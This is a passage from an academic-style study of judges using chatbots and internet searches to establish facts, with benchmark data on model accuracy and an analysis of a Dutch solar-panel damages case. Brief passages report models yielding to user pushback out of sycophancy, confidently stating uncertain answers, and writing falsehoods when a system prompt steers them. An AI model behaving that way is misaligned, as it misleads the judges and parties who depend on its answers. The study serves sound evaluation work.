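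German courts have gone much further, relying on the single sentence in section 291. *Allgemeinkundigkeit* (McCorkle, 2018) describes a flourishing practice in which judges research facts on the internet in their chambers, without the parties, and then justify doing so under that section. They have looked up the weather, terms and conditions, operating manuals, the prices of second-hand goods, and whether a Polish telephone number was a landline. In 2011 a Cologne court cited Wikipedia for the statement that epoxy resin contains harmful components. A judge named Dötsch has written approvingly of searching an internet archive for pages that no longer exist. Greger, a commentator on the German code, compares such searches to fishing trips.

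McCorkle concludes that section 291 gives judges no authority to rely on facts they find by searching the internet. The section was originally meant to let a court use what it already knew in common with everyone else. The public's belief in a fact was some indication that it was true, and relying on shared knowledge protected the judge's neutrality because the judge had not gone looking for the fact. An internet search removes both safeguards, since the judge picks the search terms, a search engine ranks the results, and the judge decides which page to believe. The result is one person's conviction, and it is circular to call it general knowledge because the judge could find it.

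She would instead have the court look at the web page as evidence, with the parties present. For weather data, price indices and other official statistics, the court could treat an online look-up like a request for information from the authority concerned. That would preserve most of the useful searches, but it would not help a judge who had asked a chatbot, because a chatbot is not an authority and its answer depends even more on the judge's wording than search results do.

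### Italian courts and the internet

Long before the internet, Italian law could treat a fact as notorious because people could look it up. Besides the cattle fairs, Calamandrei gave the example of a newly opened street. De Gasperis explains that Calamandrei considered the street's location notorious, even though most residents would not know it, because anyone interested could find it in a street directory. The internet has made many more facts this easy to find, and Italian judges have disagreed about whether that makes them notorious.

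*Usi e abusi di ChatGPT come law e fact finder* (Capasso, 2025) traces Italian rulings on whether information from the internet counts as common knowledge. In 2006, a court in Mantua held that such information was not part of the community's undisputed knowledge, even if it was easy to access. In 2012, a court in Siena took nearly the opposite view. It thought the spread of search engines called for a more modern reading of "notorious fact", and that judges had to consult the media sources available to them, starting with the web.

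The Siena court relied on a 2011 decision of the Court of Cassation that does not really support such a broad claim. The Court of Cassation had visited a religious congregation's official website to check whether the congregation was entitled to oppose an appeal. It referred only to situations that a court can verify in official sources, and did not mention notorious facts.

The Court of Cassation's criminal judges have been stricter, at least until recently. In 2016 they held that a court could not use information it had taken from Google Maps while deliberating, because the parties had played no part in obtaining it. In 2017 they allowed an appeal against a judgment that rested partly on material the lower court had found online. The lower court had called the material notorious and had not shown it to the parties first. The Court of Cassation held that a fact a judge has to search for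 is not notorious. In 2022, however, it accepted a lower court's use of Google Maps to note the distance in kilometres between the defendant's home and the victim's, because this was objective data and therefore notorious.

The last two decisions are hard to reconcile. Almost nobody knows the distance between two private homes, so the judge in the 2022 case must have searched for it, and under the 2017 reasoning that search alone should have kept the distance from counting as common knowledge. The 2022 decision makes more sense if the court was applying a test of ready verifiability, which Italian law does not officially have.

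The passage of the decision that Capasso quotes concerns only the distance. De Gasperis cites the decision more broadly, for the proposition that street images from Google Maps and Google Earth are notorious. The narrower reading seems better, because a street image may be years old and people can disagree about what it shows. Italy's highest administrative court did call Google Earth images notorious in another 2022 case, but only in passing.

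Scholars also disagree, and Auletta (2024) summarises three positions in *Accertamento del fatto e intelligenza artificiale nel processo civile*. Della Pietra would count as notorious any information that everyone can obtain at a given moment without anyone's help, even if hardly anyone has done so. Comoglio would include all information that people know to exist, whether or not it is reliable. This gives up the certainty that justified exempting notorious facts from proof. Gigliotti objects that only a legislature can exempt verifiable facts from proof, as the Americans did in Rule 201.

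Capasso argues that notoriety belongs to the fact, not to the medium in which a judge finds it, so "online facts" are neither notorious nor excluded as a class. She accepts a test from another scholar, Passanante, which requires both public data and an official source. Earthquakes listed on the national geophysics institute's website would pass, as would exchange rates from the European Central Bank and population figures from the statistics office. Anything that requires an assessment, such as the market value of a house, would fail no matter how many websites estimate it.

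For the remaining web pages, Capasso follows Ferrari's suggestion that judges use their existing power to order an inspection. A judge may inspect a building that matters to a case, and on this view may inspect a web page for the same reason. Capasso insists that the parties must still be able to comment. She and McCorkle start from different codes but reach similar conclusions. Both would let courts rely directly on official data but have them examine other pages openly.

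The judge and the parties can all inspect the same web page, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks for it. If the judge has saved the answer, the parties can examine it, but it proves only what the chatbot wrote, not that what it wrote is true.

### Auletta's case for treating the output as court knowledge

Auletta thinks a chatbot's output can be treated as something close to a notorious fact. He first rejects comparing it to a court-appointed expert's opinion. Judges tend to defer to experts, who can name their sources, but ChatGPT gave none in the solar-panel case. Auletta would have judges treat the output with the professional scepticism that the law requires of auditors, rather than defer to it.

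Auletta then argues that information gains some plausibility from being open to everybody, even before the parties have debated it. Judges as a profession have access to AI systems, so any judge can obtain the statistical results those systems return at a given time. Italian law uses the term *notorio giudiziale* for facts known to a court through its office, which De Gasperis defines as facts that a judge has learned while carrying out judicial duties but that are not formally part of the case file. Because knowledge open to every judge resembles knowledge that judges have through their office, Auletta concludes that a fact a judge can test with AI is close to a notorious fact, and perhaps to one of this judicial kind.

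Public access makes information more plausible only if people have actually looked at it and objected to the mistakes. Sailors have checked published tide tables in this way, but an answer that a chatbot writes for one judge has had no such check.

Equal access to a chatbot does not give judges equal knowledge, because its answers vary with the prompt, the version and chance. Even if the answers were identical, treating equal access as common knowledge would cover far too many facts, since judges also have equal access to search engines and libraries. Capasso quotes Patti's warning that almost every fact would become notorious without some limit on how far a judge may search.

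The analogy with court knowledge is the weakest part. What a court knows by its office usually comes from its own work, such as earlier cases in which it heard evidence on the same point. McCorkle argues that under German law this category cannot ordinarily include anything from the internet, and that courts that claim otherwise have used the wrong label. Italian scholars disagree about how judges may use such knowledge. A judge who asks ChatGPT a question during a case is learning something new for that case, which looks much more like private research than experience gained on the bench.

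Auletta limits his argument enough to make it fairly modest. A party must still allege the fact, so the judge may not use AI to introduce one that nobody raised. The opponent may deny that the fact is notorious. He also warns that this kind of notoriety is different from truth, because a model returns something like a statistical frequency, which may reflect no more than public rumour, and Italian criminal procedure bars witnesses from testifying about such rumours.

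This last concession is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Italian courts require a notorious fact to be certain, not merely probable, and a rumour is neither certain nor exempt from proof. The remaining argument is that a party's allegation becomes somewhat more believable if a chatbot confirms it. That may be true, but under article 115 the party must still prove a believable fact unless it is notorious.

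### Is the output a source at all?

In a commentary on the Dutch solar-panel judgment, P.E. Ernste did not think the judgment's figures were common knowledge, but compared ChatGPT's output to the generally accessible sources that judges sometimes consult. On that view, using ChatGPT could be acceptable if the parties had been able to debate the result.

Van Duin and Rietveld reject the comparison with a Google search. When a judge googles something, the parties can read the page the judge found and find out who wrote it. ChatGPT had no web search when the Dutch judge used it, so its output led to no original source that anyone could verify. Van Duin and Rietveld see little point in asking the parties to comment on such an answer, particularly if the parties do not know the prompt or the version. A party can object that a weather station was broken or that a survey is out of date. If a chatbot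 gives only a number, the party can only say that the number is wrong and produce a better one, which comes close to making the party disprove a fact that nobody proved.

Beekhof and de Kluiver also doubt whether text that a model generates from probabilities can count as information from a public source. They add that a hearing does not solve the problem, because the parties may have every opportunity to speak and still have nothing to check.

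The objection goes too far if it means that a court must be able to trace how a machine reached its result. Few judges could explain how Google Earth turns coordinates into a tack on a satellite image, but the Ninth Circuit could rely on the program because the same input gave the same output. A chatbot that had correctly answered many thousands of questions of a certain type might deserve similar trust for that type of question. The accuracy of current models has to be measured.

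Measuring a chatbot's accuracy requires comparing its answers with a reliable source. If such a source covers the fact in dispute, the judge should use it; otherwise, the court has no way to confirm the chatbot's particular answer. This leaves very little room for a chatbot's unsupported answer under Rule 201(b)(2), even if the chatbot is usually right.

### When the chatbot supplies a working link

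Beekhof and de Kluiver describe the common chatbots as producing a synthetic answer instead of leading the user to a source, but a chatbot with web search can do both. Van Duin and Rietveld's objection still applies to the output itself, even when it displays sources.

A court can use a chatbot to find a record and then take notice of the record instead of the chatbot's output. Suppose a judge needs to know how much rain fell in Utrecht on a certain day. A chatbot answers 12 millimetres and links to the Dutch meteorological institute. The judge opens the page, finds 12 millimetres for the right place and date, and cites the institute's record. If the chatbot had been wrong, the judge would have seen it, and a party who disagrees can challenge the measurement without knowing anything about language models.

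Auletta's argument also works better here, because every judge can read the same words on the institute's page and an official measurement is not a rumour. But the judge could have used the page anyway under Passanante's test for official data, so the argument no longer depends on the AI.

Small changes to the example change the result. If the link works but leads to a travel blog that also gives 12 millimetres, the source fails the test. If the institute's page gives 12 millimetres for a neighbouring town, the chatbot has misreported the page, and a judge who did not open it would not know.

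The case is harder if three pages give 9, 12 and 15 millimetres and the chatbot answers "about 12". One page contains that number, but none shows why it is preferable to the other two. A court that adopts the figure because the chatbot chose it is taking notice of the model's judgement, and van Duin and Rietveld's objection applies in full. It would be different if the chatbot had added up a month of official daily totals, since anyone could open the same records and repeat the addition.

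Capasso notes that under Italian law, court-appointed experts may collect information from outside the case file, but the court can rely on it only if the experts identify their sources so that the parties can check them. A judge who used a chatbot to find a web page could likewise name the page and keep a copy in case it changes.

Part of the traceability problem remains even then. The judge sees the pages the software retrieved but not the ones it passed over, and a differently worded prompt might have brought up others. McCorkle makes a similar complaint about search engines, whose rankings depend on the search terms and sometimes on the user. A search engine, however, at least shows competing pages in a list.

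For rainfall, the official record is the authoritative source. But for the lifespan of a solar panel, manufacturers, installers and researchers may all publish figures, and each link in the chatbot's answer could work but support a different one. If the judge has to choose between them, the fact is not readily verifiable, and the party that needs it should prove it in the ordinary way.

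## How accurate and how repeatable language models' factual answers are

Whether anyone can reasonably question a chatbot's accuracy depends partly on how often it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by asking a model thousands of questions with known answers and counting its mistakes. Recent results show that accuracy is improving rapidly but varies widely between models and between kinds of question.

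### Short questions with one right answer

Researchers at Google ran two useful tests on 15 models. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the first as 2,104 questions that a model must answer from training alone, such as the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. The second has 1,884 questions for models with web search. Many of these take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Three people checked every answer in both sets. The results for five of the models were:

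| Model | From memory: correct | From memory: correct when it answered | With search: correct | With search: correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 78% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 49% | 62% | 72% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 36% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 50% | 68% | 88% |

Both tests are deliberately hard. For the memory test, the researchers kept only questions that none of five other models had answered correctly, so Gemini 3 Pro's score does not mean it gets a quarter of everyday questions wrong. They also used a Gemini model to grade the answers, and a Gemini model came first, but a panel of graders from three companies produced the same ranking.

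The table can't show how much search helps, because the two tests use different questions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer model, describes a fairer comparison, in which a smaller model with search did substantially better than a larger one without it on the same short factual questions. But search makes an answer depend on the pages it finds. In *DeepStress* (2026), a simulator gave models search results that were all false on the point in question. On one set of hard questions, which the models could not answer from memory, accuracy fell almost to zero.

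Models have improved much since these tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult questions from law, health, business and other fields, which models answer without search. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark started, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models were right only slightly more often than wrong. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. The best score in the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 54, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy. On a different test of memory, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1 percent, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous generation.

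The model that answers the most questions correctly is not necessarily the best one for a court. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current benchmark, with 68 percent of questions right. The benchmark's score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable's score of 46 implies that it got about 22 percent wrong, which is roughly a quarter of the questions it tried to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score of 54, and wrong answers make up 11 percent of its responses that were not correct. Those figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and under 5 percent wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong about one time in fourteen.

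A judge should prefer the second model, because the judge will look elsewhere after a refusal but may put a wrong answer in the judgment. Developers don't always accept more refusals to get fewer wrong answers. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, also ranked first for recall but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know the right one.

Errors are much rarer in ordinary use. Aigazine reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 on prompts that resemble real conversations, where 0.8 percent of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure can be higher because a response usually contains several claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being wrong, a response with seven claims would contain an error about 5.5 percent of the time.

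Newer models are more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. The model scored 91.5 percent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. Judges' questions are often harder than those in ordinary conversation and easier than asking for the boiling point of triphosgene, so none of these figures directly measures how often a model would answer a judge incorrectly.

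### Estimates are harder to score

Judges often want an estimate, such as how long a solar panel lasts on average, but these tests mostly leave them out. Cheng and colleagues required each question in the memory test to have only one answer, and their checkers rejected answers that reliable sources disputed. About a fifth of the answers in another test, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), are numbers, but its designers reconciled conflicting sources before settling on an answer.

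The solar-panel question would probably fail these requirements, because published figures may differ and the answer depends on whether a panel's life ends when it stops working or when its output falls below some level. To score a model on it, a researcher would have to choose a reference figure and decide how much error to allow. If the reference figure were 25 years, an answer of 30 would be 20 percent too high, which a grader would mark right if the allowed error were 25 percent but wrong if it were 10 percent.

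A high score on short factual questions is only weak evidence that a model's estimates are good. A model may have learned the boiling point of a chemical from pages that all give nearly the same number, but it may have learned several different numbers for the lifespan of a solar panel and has to give one of them or a range.

### Whether confidence means anything

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a chatbot that answers 100 questions, each with a stated confidence of 90 percent, is well calibrated if 90 of the answers are right. If only 75 are right, it is overconfident, and a judge who took the stated figure at face value would expect 10 mistakes when there were actually 25.

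Good calibration would help a judge decide how much checking an answer needs, but it would not show which answers are wrong. If a well-calibrated chatbot gives 100 answers, each with 90 percent confidence, about 10 of them will be wrong.

Most benchmarks use a cruder measure, which is whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. On Google's memory test, OpenAI's o3 model declined 2 percent of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13 percent. The older o3 got slightly more right overall (57 percent against 56), but GPT-5 was right more often when it answered (64 percent against 58). GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions and was still right on only half of those it answered, so a model's choice to answer was weak evidence that its answer was correct.

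A model's tone is also an unreliable guide to its accuracy. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In *Ross*, Judge Deahl treated an unqualified yes as stronger than "it depends". That inference works only if the model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right on questions of that type, and Deahl had no measurements to show that it did.

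### Asking again

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how stable answers are on much harder questions. The study took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, and asked 20 model versions and settings who should win. When the models received only the facts and the legal issue, they gave their more common answer between 71 and 97 percent of the time. Even at 90 percent, two runs of the same question would disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

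Answers to a factual question with a well-known answer should vary less than that, because these cases had divided experienced judges. But when Suttle and Lillis made a trivial change, reversing the order in which the two sides and their arguments appeared, the winner changed in 11 percent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable model, and in 58 percent for the smallest version of GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. For most models, this was much more than repeated runs alone would explain.

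The wording of a request can also remove a model's warnings, as the reworded prompts in *Ross* suggested on a small scale. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports a test in which the research group told models that 1,000 factual questions were a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and asked for a single best guess on each. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2 percent. With it, the average rate of declining across the retested models fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. A judge who types "just give me your best estimate" may therefore lose the chatbot's most useful warning, its refusal to answer.

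New versions can also be less accurate. In the table above, GPT-5.1 scored well below the older GPT-5 on both tests. By OpenAI's own figures, as Aigazine reports them, 1.5 percent of GPT-5.1's claims were wrong, compared with 1.1 percent of GPT-5's, before GPT-5.2 improved on both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 did, so it gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score barely changed, but a judge who had learned to rely on the older model's caution could not rely on it as much in the new one.

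Sometimes nobody can rerun the old version of a model. Suttle and Lillis had to use a different version of Gemini for their follow-up experiments because the one in their main experiment was no longer available. A party who wants to repeat a judge's query a year later may have the same problem, even if the judgment records the prompt and the model's name.

### Yielding to an argument

A chatbot can also change its answer because the user pushes back. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having each model decide a case without arguments and then giving it an argument for the opposite result. They presented the argument in a fresh prompt in one version of the experiment and as the user's reply to the model's answer in the other.

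Among the larger commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7 to 11 percent of trials and GPT-5.1 in 6 to 19 percent, depending on the settings and the version of the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 to 18 percent of trials when the argument came in a fresh prompt, but in 55 to 66 percent when it came as a reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. Small models that anyone can download changed their answers in 72 to 92 percent of trials.

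These percentages probably overstate the risk for plain facts. A split appeal has no agreed right answer, and earlier research suggests that models change their answers to agree with the user more easily on subjective questions than on objective ones. An estimate falls between the two. A judge who responds to "25 to 30 years" with "isn't that rather long?" may get a lower figure and could easily mistake it for a correction. The risk is smaller if the judge gives the chatbot both sides' arguments at once, since there is no single user's opinion to agree with.

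Pressure can also come from instructions that the user never sees. Companies that build products on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Anthropic tested whether system prompts could make its models contradict what they had elsewhere said was true. Mythos 5.1 did so more readily than other recent Claude models. For example, it would write that the moon landing was faked when the system prompt steered it that way and it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless. A judge who can't read a chatbot's system prompt can't rule out that it influences the answers in less obvious ways.

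### Whether the answer matches its source

The Google researchers also tested how faithfully models report a source. They gave each model a document, sometimes legal or medical, and asked for a long answer based only on that document. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 74 percent of its answers counted as accurate. GPT-5 scored 70 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 50 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69 percent, below its predecessor, although it was much better at factual recall and search.

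AI assistants have done worse at summarizing news. Voronoi cites tests by the European Broadcasting Union in which they misrepresented news content in 45 percent of cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones covered by these tests and by Google's document test.

A judge usually needs a model to do something easier than the tasks in either test. Copying one rainfall figure from an official page is easier than summarising a whole document, so a model should make fewer mistakes. But a wrong figure with a genuine link is easier to miss than an invented court case, because anyone who looks up the case will find that it does not exist.

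### Why agreement among chatbots proves less than it seems

A judge who asks three chatbots the same question has less reason to be reassured by their agreement if the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose three models each answer 90 percent of a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, all three will be right on 729 and all three wrong on one (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000). So when they all agree, they are wrong about once in 730 times.

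Now suppose that 50 of each model's 100 mistakes are shared, because all three learned the same popular errors. They make their other 50 mistakes independently across the remaining 950 questions, and all three are right on about 808 of those. They now agree on about 858 questions and are wrong on 50 of them, or about one in 17. Each model is as accurate as before, but an answer they all agree on is over 40 times more likely to be wrong.

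The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect models to share mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same public text. Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia as the required source for their memory questions because people widely assume it is a significant part of every model's training data. The five models used to select the questions all answered the chosen ones incorrectly, although their wrong answers may have differed. Chatbots that search the web may also find the same misleading page. Repeated runs of one model, like those by Deahl's law clerks in *Ross*, are even less independent than answers from different models.

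Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, raises the same problem for whole court systems. If many courts adopt the most accurate model available, each may make fewer mistakes, but they will tend to make them in the same kinds of case. A later judge who found the same figure in ten judgments might take it for ten separate findings when it was one model's error repeated. Corbo also suggests comparing several models to guard against litigants who try to manipulate one of them. This is sensible, but it is most useful when the models disagree, because the judge then knows that at least one of them is wrong.

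### Comparison with people and encyclopedias

On some questions, the best models are now more accurate than experts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, people with relevant doctorates score 65 percent and skilled non-experts with web access score 34 percent, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96 percent. The questions are multiple choice and test reasoning as well as knowledge, so the result does not show how accurate models are about the price of a used car or the life of a solar panel. But a judge who researches a technical question alone with a search engine is in much the same position as the non-experts, and would probably do worse than a good chatbot.

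None of these tests included judges, so they don't measure how often judges' own assumptions are wrong. Individual mistakes are easy to find, such as the Canadian trial judge's theory about gloves and garbage bags. The trial would have been better if a chatbot had prompted that judge to reconsider.

The Google researchers accepted a memory question only if a Wikipedia page supported the answer. A model could therefore get a perfect score by reproducing facts from Wikipedia, which the Eighth Circuit, in *Badasa*, did not consider reliable enough to support an asylum decision. An encyclopedia that is accurate enough on average to grade a test can still be a poor basis for deciding one person's case.

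### Wrong too often, or impossible to check

People who object to judges using chatbots often treat two separate complaints as one. The first is that the answers are too often wrong. This was a strong objection in 2023 and 2024 but is much weaker now. Anyone who still relies on it has to specify the model, the kind of question and whether the chatbot could search the web, and should expect any error rates they cite to be out of date within months.

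The other complaint is that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it is wrong. If models answered 99.9 percent of judges' questions correctly and 2,000 judges each asked one, about two judges would get a wrong answer, and it would be as fluent as the correct ones. A more accurate model makes such errors rarer, but it gives the losing party no new way to find them. It may even make them less likely to be caught, because judges who almost always get good answers have less reason to check.

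Courts use almanacs even though they contain misprints, because misprints are rare. The same reasoning could support relying on a language model for a narrow type of question on which it has an excellent record. It is much weaker when based on a model's overall accuracy score, because judges do not ask a random selection of questions.

Suppose a model gets 99 percent of routine questions right and 75 percent of obscure ones. It will score 96.6 percent on a benchmark that is nine-tenths routine questions, but if half the questions courts ask it are obscure, it will be right only 87 percent of the time. To decide how far to trust a single answer, a judge would need to know whether the question was routine or obscure, and the model's answers may sound equally confident in both cases.

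## Estimates and averages used to fix a sum of money

Judges who award damages often have to estimate quantities nobody has measured, such as the electricity a set of solar panels would have produced over the next fifteen years. In the Dutch solar-panel case, the judge took some of these numbers from ChatGPT. Courts have more freedom when they estimate a loss than when they take judicial notice of a fact, so the judgment is easier to defend than most of its critics allowed, though this defence covers only part of what the judge did.

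### Two neighbours and a roof extension

A neighbour complained that a homeowner's roof extension had reduced the output of solar panels dating from 2009. According to van Duin and Rietveld, the neighbour claimed that the panels had become 77 percent less profitable. A subdistrict judge of the Gelderland District Court decided the case on 7 June 2024. The court published the judgment on 26 July, which Capasso mistakes for the date of the decision.

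DutchNews.nl's *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024) quotes the judge's estimate, made "partly on the basis of ChatGPT", that solar panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years on average. The judge settled on 27.5 years, and also used ChatGPT to help set the average price of electricity at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. Assuming this price would stay roughly the same, the loss came to about €2,250.

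ChatGPT also contributed to a finding that damaged insulation material was no longer usable. This use is harder to defend than the other two, because whether insulation can be reused depends on what it is made of and how badly it is damaged, and a person who looked at it could have told the court both.

A spokesman for the court said that ChatGPT had been one of several sources and had not been decisive. That is plausible, since 25 to 30 years is a common lifespan for a solar panel. But the judge cited only ChatGPT in the sentence that sets the lifespan, and citing a better source, if there was one, would have avoided most of the criticism. The judge also multiplied by the 27.5 years, so a different number would have changed the result however little the judge relied on ChatGPT.

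One internet expert called the judge's conduct "ridiculous". But Bart Custers, a professor of law and data science, thought judges could use ChatGPT without causing problems if they had clear ground rules, according to Leiden University's *Bart Custers writes blog post on judge who used ChatGPT* (2024).

### Rebuilding the calculation

The loss is the product of three numbers:

loss = electricity lost per year × years the panels had left × price per kWh

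At €0.30 per kWh, €2,250 pays for 7,500 kWh. How much the panels lost each year depends on how old they were when the extension went up. Suppose, for illustration, that they were twelve and a half years old. A lifespan of 27.5 years would leave them another 15, so they would lose 500 kWh a year, worth €150. If only the lifespan changes, the results are:

| Assumed lifespan | Years left | Electricity lost | Loss | Compared with the judge's figure |
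|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 12.5 | 6,250 kWh | €1,875 | 17% lower |
| 27.5 years | 15 | 7,500 kWh | €2,250 | |
| 30 years | 17.5 | 8,750 kWh | €2,625 | 17% higher |
| 40 years | 27.5 | 13,750 kWh | €4,125 | 83% higher |

The last row is included because DutchNews.nl reported that some experts think panels can last up to 40 years. That is a maximum, so it probably overstates the average.

These percentages depend on the age of the panels, which dated from 2009 and were at most about 15 years old when the judge decided the case. For any age up to 15, a lifespan of 25 years lowers the loss by 9 to 20 percent, and one of 30 years raises it by the same amount. A lifespan of 40 years raises it by 45 to 100 percent. So if the true average lay within ChatGPT's range, the judge's figure was off by a few hundred euros at most, but if the most optimistic experts were right, the claimant may have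 received only half the money due.

A more recent report for the Dutch government's enterprise agency, *Rapport economische levensduurverlenging zonnestroomsystemen* (Jansen, Favrin and van Oppen, 2026), puts the technical life of solar panels at well over 25 years. That supports the bottom of ChatGPT's range but gives no upper limit. The report also found that owners of business roofs had removed their systems early in fewer than a quarter of projects. A judge who asks a chatbot for "the average lifespan" therefore also leaves open whether to count panels removed early.

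### The price of electricity

The electricity price matters at least as much as the lifespan of the panels, which got most of the attention. Every cent per kWh changes the loss by €75. The judge did not need ChatGPT for the average price in 2024, which is easy to verify in official statistics. The assumption that the price would stay roughly the same until the panels wore out is a forecast that no source could have verified.

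A more detailed forecast might include the yearly decline in the panels' output. Energievergelijk.nl's *Aannames* (2024), a list of assumptions from a Dutch price-comparison site, puts this decline at 0.7 percent a year. If the lost output in the example above starts at 500 kWh in the first year and shrinks at the same rate, the financial loss falls by about 5 percent, to €2,140.

The end of net metering has a much larger effect. Under this Dutch scheme, households subtract the electricity they feed into the grid from the electricity they take out, so each kWh from their panels is worth the full retail price. Energievergelijk.nl assumed that the scheme would end after December 2026 and that households use about 30 percent of their solar power directly. If the shading began in mid-2021 and the owner gets 5 cents for each kWh fed into the grid from 2027, the average value of a lost kWh drops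 that year from 30 cents to 12.5 (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 5). The total loss over five and a half years at the old value and nine and a half at the new one is about €1,420, 37 percent less than the judge's figure.

The 5 cents is invented, and a judge in June 2024 could reasonably have decided not to predict energy policy. Still, this assumption changes the result more than the choice between 25 and 30 years does. A party who knew the judge's planned calculation could have pointed this out without knowing anything about ChatGPT.

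### Estimating a loss and taking notice of a fact

Dutch law allowed the judge to estimate the loss. flib.nl's *Judge uses ChatGPT* explains that the parties had not supplied enough information for an exact figure, so the judge applied article 6:97 of the Dutch Civil Code, which covers losses that a court cannot determine precisely. According to CMS's *Netherlands lower court use of GenAI in a ruling sparks controversy*, a Dutch court should make the estimate itself if it can, and otherwise refer the matter to a separate procedure. Without this power, a claimant who had clearly suffered a loss might get nothing because the amount depended on something that nobody can measure yet, such as future sunshine.

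Courts can take judicial notice only of facts that are certain. A figure that a court has to estimate because the amount of a loss is uncertain can hardly qualify, and the experts' disagreement about how long panels last also counts against notice.

The judge used the word "estimates", so it is fairer to read the judgment as applying article 6:97 than as a failed attempt at judicial notice. That reading supports the judgment only if the power to estimate also covers the numbers that go into an estimate.

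Suppose the claimant's meter showed a loss of 480 kWh in one year and 520 kWh in the next. A judge who assumes a loss of 500 kWh for later years is estimating from evidence that both neighbours have seen, whereas asking ChatGPT how long panels last adds new information to the case. Beekhof and de Kluiver cite the Gelderland judgment in a footnote to their warning that judges who research facts with AI can easily end up supplementing the facts, which article 149 normally forbids.

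The Dutch Supreme Court requires a fair hearing even when a court is only estimating damages, as CMS notes. The power to estimate therefore lets the judge give a less exact answer, but it does not let the judge rely on material the parties have had no chance to comment on. (Whether their comments would have cured the problem is disputed.)

If the judge had written that solar panels last a few decades and that these probably had about 15 years left, few people would have objected, even though that guess would have been cruder than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT probably improved the estimate. But the neighbours could have recognised a crude guess as a guess and argued with it, whereas "25 to 30 years" looks like the result of research that they had no way to examine.

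### The average panel and these panels

Capasso thinks the judge's method was plainly wrong, though the result may have been right. The judge needed to know how much longer the panels on this roof would last, and an average for solar panels does not establish that.

Capasso relies on a distinction from *Franzese*, a 2002 criminal case in which Italy's Court of Cassation held that a judge may not infer from a statistic alone that a defendant's omission caused a death or injury. The judge must also check whether the statistic holds in the particular case, given the evidence, and rule out other causes. Capasso thinks the Dutch judge skipped this check. She argues that an Italian judge would have had to appoint an expert under article 61 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets judges call on people with specialist technical knowledge.

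*Franzese* sets a demanding standard because it concerned criminal responsibility, and a civil court estimating a few thousand euros does not need the same certainty. But the objection also has a mathematical basis that does not depend on Italian law. An average lifespan counts from installation and includes panels that failed early. Panels that have already lasted twelve years are not among those early failures, so on average they will last longer than the general figure suggests.

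Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of all panels last 11 years and the rest last 33. The average is 27.5 years, the same as the judge's figure. But panels that still work after 12.5 years must belong to the longer-lived group, so they have 20.5 years left instead of 15. At €150 a year, the loss is €3,075 instead of €2,250. Real lifespans are more spread out, and the effect may be much smaller, but it always favours the owner of panels that have already lasted a while.

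Courts use averages for individual people. When they compensate someone for a permanent injury, they often consult life tables, which show how many more years people of a given age live on average. This average is relevant to the claimant because it covers only people who have reached the same age, and a court can adjust it if the claimant is seriously ill. For solar panels, the equivalent would be the average remaining life of panels of the same age and type, adjusted for their condition. The judge could have asked ChatGPT for this figure, though it might have had little data on which to base an answer.

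An expert could have inspected the panels, but an expert's figure can also be inadequate. Capasso mentions a 2010 decision in which the Court of Cassation overturned a damages figure because the court-appointed expert had referred to "market prices" without stating them, so nobody could follow how the expert had reached the total. The €0.30 figure is better in this respect because the judgment at least states it.

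### When an expert costs more than the dispute

The obvious answer to Capasso is that nobody should pay an expert €1,500 to value a loss of €2,250. Courts have the power to estimate losses partly so that small claims don't cost more to decide than they are worth. If Dutch judges had to appoint an expert whenever a calculation included a technical number, many people with modest but genuine losses would give up their claims.

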